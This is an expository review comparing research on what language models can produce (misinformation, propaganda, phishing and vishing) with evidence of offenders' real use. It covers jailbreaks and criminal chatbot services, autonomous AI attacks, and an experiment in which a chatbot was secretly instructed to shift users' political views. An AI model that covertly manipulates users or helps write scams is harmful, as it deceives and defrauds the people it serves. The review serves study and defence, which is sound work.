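# Evidence that language models can produce misinformation and other malicious output, compared with their use in real cybercrime

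## Two kinds of evidence and the gap between them

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text or computer code on request. Since 2019, researchers have shown that LLMs can write false news stories, malicious code and phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. These results are capability evidence, which researchers gather by requesting harmful output under test conditions and examining it. Use evidence concerns what offenders do with LLMs, and it has to come from places where offenders leave traces, such as the forums where they talk, the accounts that AI companies close, and the computers that investigators examine after a break-in.

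For several years, researchers kept demonstrating new abilities in language models, while people who looked for criminals using those abilities found fairly little. This gap has since narrowed, at least for computer intrusion, so any claim about it needs a date. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving beyond simple requests to autonomous systems of several AI programs working together. The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, published advice on attacks of that kind in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

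### Language models and their guardrails

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. That description is still roughly accurate. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. To write, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this procedure separates a bank's genuine security notice from a forged one, because either is a likely continuation of the right request.

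*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares the two main ways to put a finished model to a particular use. One is to write a suitable request, or prompt. The other is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning costs more and needs suitable data, and the criminal products Lin and colleagues examined mostly relied on prompts.

Developers add guardrails to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A usage policy forbids fraud and malicious code. Further training with human feedback teaches the model to refuse such requests, and separate filters check the text it produces. Companies also watch accounts and ban some of them. A jailbreak is a request worded to bypass a model's guardrails.

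An uncensored model needs no jailbreak because its guardrails were removed or never added. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's supervision. A model can have either property without the other. Meta's Llama 2 was open-weight but had restrictions, which a variant called Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored lacked. Lin and colleagues also class OpenAI's Davinci-003 as uncensored, although users could reach it only through OpenAI's interface. Whether a model is hosted or downloaded affects what evidence is available, because a company can see what customers ask a model it hosts but receives no record from downloaded copies.

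A criminal AI service is a chatbot that sellers advertise to offenders. It is usually a jailbroken or uncensored model under a new name, and WormGPT is one of the best-known examples. Lin and colleagues coined "Malla" for malicious applications built on language models, including free public projects and services for sale.

The newest element is the agent, a model connected to tools and run in a loop. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses coding assistants to explain how agents work. The model writes an instruction, such as to read a file. The surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. Many steps can follow in this way without a person directing each one.

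### How offenders divide the work

Hughes and colleagues describe cybercrime as closer to an industry than to the work of one person who writes the phishing email, builds the fake website, breaks into the account and takes the money. The hackers of the 1980s and early 1990s were few and fairly skilled, and they built their own tools. Later arrivals used other people's tools without really understanding them, so a second trade grew up in helping customers set them up. Producers eventually found that they could earn more by renting out the tool and the help together.

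The result is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which specialists sell or rent tools, access and labour to other offenders. Some break into computer systems and sell the access, while others rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under remote control. Most offenders work from scripts, website templates and ready-written code that circulate in the forums. The organiser of a phishing campaign may write almost nothing, because the message and the false login page come from a template and a hired service sends the mail.

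Language models enter a market that already supplies text and code cheaply. According to Hughes and colleagues, a key obstacle to growth for many cybercrime businesses is the "boring" work of administration, customer service and cashing out, which means turning the proceeds into money the offender can spend. Better-written emails do little to help with these tasks.

### Four steps from ability to damage

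Between what a model can do and what a victim loses there are four separate claims:

1. The model can produce the harmful output.
2. The output gives uplift: an offender does better, cheaper or faster with the model than with the tools already available.
3. Offenders adopt it, in real offences or in preparing them.
4. Harm rises above what it would otherwise have been.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a phishing email that pretends to come from a parcel company, and receives a fluent, believable message. This shows that the model can write such an email, but not that it helps an offender who already has a fluent template copied word for word from a genuine delivery notice. Measuring uplift requires sending both versions to comparable groups of people and counting the responses. If 30 people in a thousand fell for the template and 45 in a thousand fell for the model's message (the numbers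 are invented), the model's version would produce 50% more victims, a large improvement for the offender.

The offender may still not switch. They may not have heard of the result, may distrust a chatbot that keeps a record of its users, or may be satisfied with 30 victims. Even if they do switch, losses may not rise by half, because the money has to leave through bank accounts that the offender controls. If those accounts can handle only 20 victims a week, losses will be the same whether 30 people respond or 45.

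Inferring what language models can do from evidence of crime is no safer. Phishing losses might jump because someone leaked a large list of email addresses. Brisk sales of a criminal chatbot would show that offenders were buying it, but not that it worked. Lin and colleagues tried to link output to use by comparing messages that criminal AI services had written for them with real phishing emails. They found no close match, but they had only 71 real emails to compare, and a different prompt would have produced different wording.

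Sometimes one piece of evidence covers more than one step. If investigators recover an agent's records from a server used in a real break-in, they learn that the model could do the work and that an offender used it to do so. They still don't know whether a person with ordinary tools would have got in anyway.

### Where researchers drew the contrast

In their 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had used language models to produce misinformation, fake user profiles, spear phishing (phishing tailored to a chosen target), malware and hateful memes. Hazell, for instance, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to research targets and write spear-phishing messages, and Gupta and colleagues obtained malware from a jailbroken ChatGPT. As far as Lin and colleagues knew, none of these researchers had studied malicious services in real cybercrime.

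That remark is about where researchers had looked. Criminals could have been using language models heavily without anyone having documented it yet, and Lin and colleagues themselves went on to describe 212 Mallas and a growing trade.

Hughes and colleagues observe that the largest body of empirical academic work consists of simulations in which security researchers jailbreak models and test them in a laboratory. They call this research "a poor guide to actual adoption pathways and utility" in the criminal underground. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that most forum members cannot. A technique may work but add nothing to a criminal business, or it may cost more than the old script it would replace. They draw a comparison with Rowhammer, a technically complex attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. Researchers know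 it well, but it hardly features in actual crime.

Hughes and colleagues are also wary of much of the evidence about criminal use. Security companies have reason to present a few experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon, and AI companies generally do not publish the data behind their reports. The researchers preferred to read what offenders wrote to each other on forums, and found little disruption in discussions up to 10 December 2025.

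The argument fits ordinary forum members best. Hughes and colleagues leave state hackers and serious organised crime out of their study, and a well-funded state team, like a laboratory and unlike a forum, has money, trained staff and time to experiment. A demonstration that poorly predicts what offenders will do this year can also be a fairly good forecast of what they will do in five years, once the models have become cheaper and more reliable. Much of the dispute is about whether the early experiments were misleading or just ahead of their time.

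### From GPT-2 to November 2026

The gap already existed on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not release the full GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications" and published a much smaller version instead. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, the company switched to a "staged release", publishing steadily larger versions with time between them to study the effects. The February version was 8% of the size of the full model, and the next was roughly a quarter. By August OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. It planned to publish the whole model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

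No such change came, and OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019, along with its findings. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. Yet OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as the text grew more reliable and coherent.

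Three years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave offenders an easy way to try a far better model. The earliest services for offenders that Lin and colleagues could date appeared in April 2023, and WormGPT followed in July. Hughes and colleagues saw developers advertising new services on most of the major forums until late 2024, but found very little discussion of whether they were useful.

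AI companies' own records give a different view of the next period. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This count includes only cases that the company caught on its own service, and would leave out an offender running an open-weight model at home, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such use is.

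In a forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to break into computers. Reports in the autumn of 2026 were consistent with this. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), published on 9 September, summarised Google's finding that criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks.

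Google's next report, on 16 November, described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Until then, Google had described AI mainly as a way to speed up work that people directed. The analysts did not name the group responsible or say whether a state backed it. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that both state-linked and criminal groups were using AI more.

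Eight days later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But attackers could now search faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost.

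## Experiments on machine-written misinformation and propaganda

Producing misinformation was one of the first harmful uses of language models that researchers tested. Misinformation is any false or partly false claim, including an honest mistake, while disinformation is deliberate. Propaganda is writing meant to shift opinion, and some of it is true.

From 2019 on, experimenters measured whether a model writes the text on request, whether readers can tell it from human writing, whether they believe it, and whether it changes their opinions. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that people mostly could not tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones, but that reading the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy.

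### Getting a model to write it

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text, but its users had little control over what it wrote. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave users more control with Grover, a model they trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. They split each article into its website, date, authors, headline and body, and trained Grover to predict some of these parts from the others. Someone who entered a false headline about vaccines, a date and the New York Times's web address would get an article in that newspaper's style. Grover could then add an author's name and write a more realistic headline. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2, and took two weeks to train.

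GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could imitate extremist writing without special training. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) compared it with GPT-2, which researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned on extremist writing the year before. The fine-tuning had taken 10 to 12 hours of computing, and everything the tuned model wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. Without examples, it gave neutral and mostly correct answers about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but once the prompt included some answers from a believer's point of view, it answered the same questions the way a believer would. It also wrote neo-Nazi forum threads in which several members talked to one another.

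McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, rather than picking the best of many. But they relied on their own judgement, as specialists in extremism, that the posts would pass as genuine in extremist communities. It would be much harder to test ethically whether the posts would draw anyone in.

In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Buchanan and colleagues divided a disinformation campaign into six writing tasks. They reported that GPT-3 was best at producing many short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, though they tested this only on a small scale. It also imitated QAnon's style easily, but they could not say how potential followers would respond.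 Its drafts tended to lose focus and drift towards extreme views. The results improved when a skilled person wrote the prompts and edited the output. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would help human propagandists produce more without replacing all of them.

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) measured how often a model fails to produce what it is asked for, which the evidence above doesn't show. The researchers asked GPT-3 for tweets on 11 subjects that attract false claims, including vaccines, 5G and the flat Earth. It produced accurate tweets for 99 of the 101 requests for them, and false tweets for 80 of 102. The researchers call the failures "disobedience", in quotation marks because the model has no intentions. Their count can't distinguish a guardrail from a model that happened to write something true. The failures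 also matter little to a propagandist, who can discard them, as Spitale and colleagues did before showing the tweets to anyone.

Qu and colleagues did similar work with images in 2023, using image generators to make new variants of hateful memes. Their work is also evidence of what a model will produce, but it doesn't show how the memes affect the people who see them.

### Telling it from human writing

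Spitale and colleagues mixed their machine-written tweets with real tweets that made true and false claims on the same subjects, then showed them to 697 people, mostly in English-speaking countries. Participants had to say whether each tweet was true and whether a person or a machine had written it. Their average score on authorship was 0.50, no better than chance.

Participants correctly identified 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of GPT-3's, so they answered "human" 63% of the time for both kinds. Their confidence that they could spot machine text fell from 2.69 to 1.70 on a five-point scale after the test.

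Software did better at detecting machine-written articles, under favourable conditions. Zellers and colleagues built a detector from Grover itself and trained it on 5,000 of Grover's articles. It distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors. A platform facing a real campaign might not know which model the propagandist was using, or have thousands of confirmed examples.

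In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how well misinformation written by a language model can be detected as false, rather than as machine-written. They took misinformation about COVID-19 that people had written, reduced each piece to its core story, and had GPT-3 write a new version from that outline. Each pair told the same false story, so any differences lay in the writing. GPT-3's versions tended to add detail, express uncertainty, draw conclusions and adopt a personal tone. Existing software for spotting misinformation performed significantly worse on them. Journalists advise readers to look for evidence, named sources and an acknowledgement of limitations, but GPT-3's misinformation tended to have all three.

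Labelling machine-written text may not make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by either an AI or a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the messages shifted their views by almost 10 points regardless of the label. If that holds more widely, the many findings that readers can't identify machine text are weak evidence of how vulnerable they are to it.

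### Belief

Zellers and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate the trustworthiness of articles from 1 to 3. Three people rated each article. The 100 articles from propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and the 100 versions Grover wrote from the same headlines and other details averaged 2.42.

The difference is statistically significant, but Zellers and colleagues asked raters whether the article "read like it comes from a trustworthy source", a question meant to emphasise style. An article can sound trustworthy without persuading readers of its claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. When Grover wrote ordinary news from the details of real news stories, the raters preferred the journalists' articles. Grover may have improved on the propaganda partly because propaganda websites are badly written.

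Spitale and colleagues asked participants directly whether tweets were true. Participants correctly rejected 92% of the false tweets by real users and 89% of those by GPT-3, which means they failed to reject 8% and 11% respectively. The difference is three percentage points, or a relative increase of more than a third in successful deceptions. Spitale and colleagues call the effect small. GPT-3 had a bigger advantage with accurate tweets. Participants recognised 84% of its accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of those by real users.

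These people knew they were being tested and that some of the tweets were false. People reading their usual feeds get no such warning, so they could believe a larger share of the false tweets they come across. The share could also be smaller, because many people would scroll past without reading.

### From group averages to an effect size

Whether people believe a claim does not always predict their opinion on a policy, so some experimenters measured opinion directly. Buchanan and colleagues found that the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The doubling is hard to interpret without the starting share, because a rise from 5% to 10% and one from 40% to 80% are both doublings.

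For *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took six English-language articles from covert propaganda campaigns that probably had links to the Russian or Iranian state. GPT-3 then wrote articles on the same topics, with other articles in its prompt as a guide to style and length. The researchers discarded only the results that were too short or too long. They asked 8,221 Americans how far they agreed with each original article's main claim. The averages in the second column below come from Vice's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing*, and the other figures are calculated from them.

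| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim | Gain over control | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic (control) | 24.4% | | |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 0.54 |
| GPT-3's article | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 0.44 |

The gain is 19.1 percentage points (43.5 minus 24.4). To compare it with results from experiments that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. For a yes-or-no answer, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. In the control group p is 0.244, so the standard deviation is 0.43 and the gain is 0.191 / 0.43, or 0.44 standard deviations.

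GPT-3's articles had a large effect compared with the control group, but that group read no article, so this measures the effect of reading a one-sided article at all. GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda, which is the better test of the model's ability. Its articles had an effect of 19.1 points, compared with 23.0 for the originals, or 83% as much, so Vice's "just as persuasive" is generous. When a fluent English speaker edited the prompts or picked out the best articles, GPT-3's output became more persuasive, and under certain conditions it matched the originals.

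A propagandist who already had the originals would therefore not have got more persuasive articles by using a language model. But the model could let a foreign agency produce articles of nearly the same quality with fewer writers and less knowledge of English.

Goldstein and colleagues found much more movement in opinion than Kreps and colleagues did. This may be partly because Goldstein and colleagues used GPT-3, which produces better prose than GPT-2. But human propaganda also moved their respondents by 23 points, so the model can't be the whole explanation. They asked whether people agreed with the main claim of an article they had just read, and that is easier to influence than an answer to the broader foreign policy question that Kreps and colleagues asked.

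### Arguing with a chatbot

All of those experiments used models now several generations old, and most had people read a finished text. Later researchers let participants argue with the model. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, Hause Lin's team used conversations of about six minutes to move American voters' support for candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

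It is unclear whether conversation itself makes language models more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared several kinds of machine persuasion, including messages tailored to the individual and a back-and-forth exchange. All of them changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor interaction did much better than a single generic message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. In 2025, Hackenburg's team had run experiments with 19 models and 76,977 people, and found that the best instruction for making a chatbot persuasive was to supply plenty of information. For the new experiments, first published in June 2026, they recruited skilled human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters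 chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary members of the public shifted their partners' ratings by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, and the debaters shifted them by 8.3 points more. AI shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

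The AI's advantage over the human debaters seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and no longer outperformed the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

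Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with participants' sense that their partner had lied to them (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Instructing a model to persuade people with information was enough to produce some false claims, so a propagandist would not necessarily have to ask for lies.

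Conversations with AI also changed behaviour in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's remaining effect is still remarkable for a single conversation that typically took place ten months earlier, though it is only about a seventh of the original.

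### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Unlike the researchers in every experiment so far, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, left it to chance whether the persuasion took place. They built their own chatbot, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, when the participants had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

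For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or household finances. The remaining participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation about basic income with a chatbot that argued openly against their view, as in a conventional survey experiment.

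The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, similar to the 0.44 for GPT-3's propaganda articles. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034. On the participants' five-point scale, these shifts are about half a point and a twentieth of a point. Velez and colleagues also estimated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1. The margin of error for the covert campaign is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect could be zero.

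One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. They had chosen basic income because it touches on many other subjects. Only 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, and 0.3% concerned immigration.

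The rarity of the argument only partly explains the covert chatbot's small effect. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

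The design made persuasion easier in some ways, since the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans hold firm views on basic income. But the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained, and they did not train the model further to make it more persuasive, as a determined company could. Although the attempt at persuasion was mild, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

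The experiment tests one threat, a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot to influence its customers. A foreign propagandist usually has no such access to users and has to find an audience some other way, so the 1-point result is not an estimate of what fake accounts or false news sites can achieve.

### What forced exposure leaves out

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure", meaning that participants read the article because it is the next page of the survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, two steps that this design merges. A CSET report on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) lists four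 requirements for running one with a language model: the model must exist, the propagandists must have reliable access to it, they must distribute what it writes, and the text must affect someone. In a survey experiment, the researchers handle distribution by showing the text to participants.

The effect of propaganda depends heavily on how many people read it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in a hundred comes across an article like GPT-3's and half of those read it properly. With the 19.1-point effect measured for GPT-3's articles, roughly one adult in a thousand would change their mind (19.1% of 0.5%). If the effect then faded as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, about one adult in 7,000 would still hold the new opinion some months later. A model that writes twice as well could at most double that number, whereas reaching ten times as many people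 would multiply it by ten.

Surveys also secure participants' attention. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study spent a median of 14 minutes on their conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that such sustained engagement is hard to reproduce without payment. People who seek out political conversations with a chatbot are also likely to be unusually interested in politics, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

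These experiments also leave out the opposing arguments that people usually hear. A respondent who has just read that sanctions are a mistake gives an opinion within minutes, before a friend, a newspaper or a rival campaign has had a chance to reply. If both sides use equally capable models, their efforts may largely cancel out, and an experiment that presents only one side can't detect that. The experiments don't test whether people want more misinformation than they can already find.

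Forced exposure can also lead experiments to underestimate the danger. Participants typically use an unfamiliar chatbot once, while a real one could try to persuade someone for months and draw on information about them. Velez and colleagues designed their experiment partly to give the chatbot those advantages, and the effect was still slight. But chatbots may have more opportunities to persuade as people ask them more questions, and a one-point shift can decide a close election.

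## Experiments on phishing and scam messages

The five stages of a phishing attack are choosing targets, researching them, writing a message, getting it delivered, and collecting passwords or money from whoever responds. Spear phishing depends on research about each recipient, which mass phishing largely skips. Language models could help at every stage, but experimenters have concentrated on research and writing, and most measured success by counting clicks on a link.

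Most of these trials were more realistic than the propaganda experiments because participants received the messages in their own inboxes instead of on a survey page.

### Emails that nobody received

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, tested the research and writing stages of spear phishing, with British Members of Parliament as the targets. A short program written by GPT-4 collected the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 condensed each page into a biography. OpenAI's models then used the biographies to write personalised emails to more than 600 MPs. The older GPT-3's message was generic, while GPT-4's mentioned one MP's career, family background and politics. Hazell admits that parts of the emails were "exaggerated or contrived".

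Each email cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell estimated that generating 1,000 emails with Anthropic's Claude would cost $10 and take less than two hours. But he sent none of the emails to the MPs, so his experiment didn't measure how many would have clicked. MPs are also unusually easy to research, since each has a Wikipedia page.

### Automated emails against human experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, did send their emails. In 2024 they recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

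| Message | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|
| Control: real spam, reworded to pass email filters | 3 of 26 (11.5%) |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| Personal emails, fully automated | 14 of 26 (53.8%) |
| Personal emails, automated and then checked by people | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

For the automated emails, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. The profiles were accurate and had enough detail in 88% of cases, and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants were easier to find because of the details they had given at sign-up. An automated email cost about four cents. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four people and took an average of 34 minutes per person.

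The click rates of 53.8% and 54.2% look like a tie, but the groups were small. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. The first step is to calculate the standard error of the difference, where p is the click rate and n the number of people in each group:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.538 × 0.462/26 + 0.542 × 0.458/24) = 0.141

The automated emails did 0.3 percentage points worse than the experts' email, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28 points worse to 27 points better. Narrowing the margin of error from about 28 points to 5 would take about 760 people per group. The automated emails beat the control message by 42 points, with an interval from about 20 to 65, so that advantage is much more certain.

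A formatting error may also have affected the experts' result. It turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of their 24 emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 people who received the email as intended, five clicked (38%). Heiding and colleagues point out that the difference could easily be chance, but it makes the tie with the automated emails look even less certain.

The control message was also less personal than the others and had a different subject, so authorship was not the only difference. Subject alone can have a large effect on click rates. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. The average click rate was 13.3%, but the rate for a message about a threat to students' course registration was 37.3%.

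### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test of AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers, who were members of a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Journalists at Reuters (2025) helped design the test. They had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three of these emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked.

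This trial had no human-written email for comparison, so it can't measure uplift. As a rough benchmark, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent their own employees millions of test emails in a year, 5.8% of which deceived the recipient. Because that figure is a share of emails, it can't be compared directly with the 11% of people deceived in the trial. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, so the comparable figure is 12 in 268, or 4.5%, slightly below the benchmark. Retired volunteers and company employees may respond differently, as may people reading different messages.

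Reuters acknowledges that choosing the best emails probably raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen think other features of the study lowered it, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Meta AI's emails drew eight of the 12 clicks, and ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's drew none, but the journalists warn against ranking the chatbots from these results.

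### A trial with 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) included enough people to compare machine and human writing more precisely. The researchers worked with a German university that regularly sends its staff imitation phishing emails as training. Given only email addresses, their system searched the web, wrote a profile of each person, chose a suitable invented sender and composed an email. It used only open-weight models, which ran on the researchers' own computers.

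| Message | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by language models | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personal, by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Same text for everyone, by a language model | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Same text for everyone, by people | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the first group, as a share of all 3,310 emails sent. They conclude that personalisation by language models almost tripled the click rate.

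That comparison overstates the effect of personalisation, because the system could write personal emails only to people with information about them online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who had public information, and their click rates averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups. Among people with public information, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. It hardly helped for those with the most information online, of whom 6.3% clicked on personal emails, compared with 5.3% and 5.6% for the two generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, which left fewer concrete details in the email.

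The researcher who wrote by hand had five minutes to study each person and two minutes to write, and still got more than twice the models' click rate. With 99 recipients, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 16% to 33%, well above the models' 10%. However, the human rate comes from only one writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing.

This result differs from the apparent tie in Heiding and colleagues' trial, perhaps because Czybik and colleagues used small local models rather than Claude. In a small additional test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did. Heiding's experts also wrote one email for a whole group, while Czybik's researcher wrote a new one for each person.

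Czybik and colleagues review earlier trials, whose results are also mixed. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding's group compared GPT-4 with human methods on 112 people. GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. Bethany and colleagues found in a university trial with 9,129 participants that a model's emails could match human ones. Weinz and colleagues tested 36,699 people in several organisations and recorded click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. None of these trials tailored emails to individuals.

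### Phone calls and week-long conversations

Many scams depend on a conversation, which a fixed template can't supply. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for vishing, or phishing by telephone. Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a reply, and a synthetic voice spoke it. The researchers paid 240 people to play an employee of an invented company who had access to confidential information. When the system called them, 52% revealed some of that information.

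Warnings reduced the success rate from 77% among participants who had heard nothing about the risk to 33% among those given the most explicit warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how wary the participants were. But no human caller attempted the same task, and the participants had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have thought that answering questions was part of the role.

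The system used ready-made voices, so the experiment doesn't test cloned voices that imitate a relative or a manager. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether participants could tell human speakers from synthetic voices when both read the same scam scripts. This doesn't measure whether the scam would work, because a person who can't recognise a synthetic voice may still refuse to give it a password.

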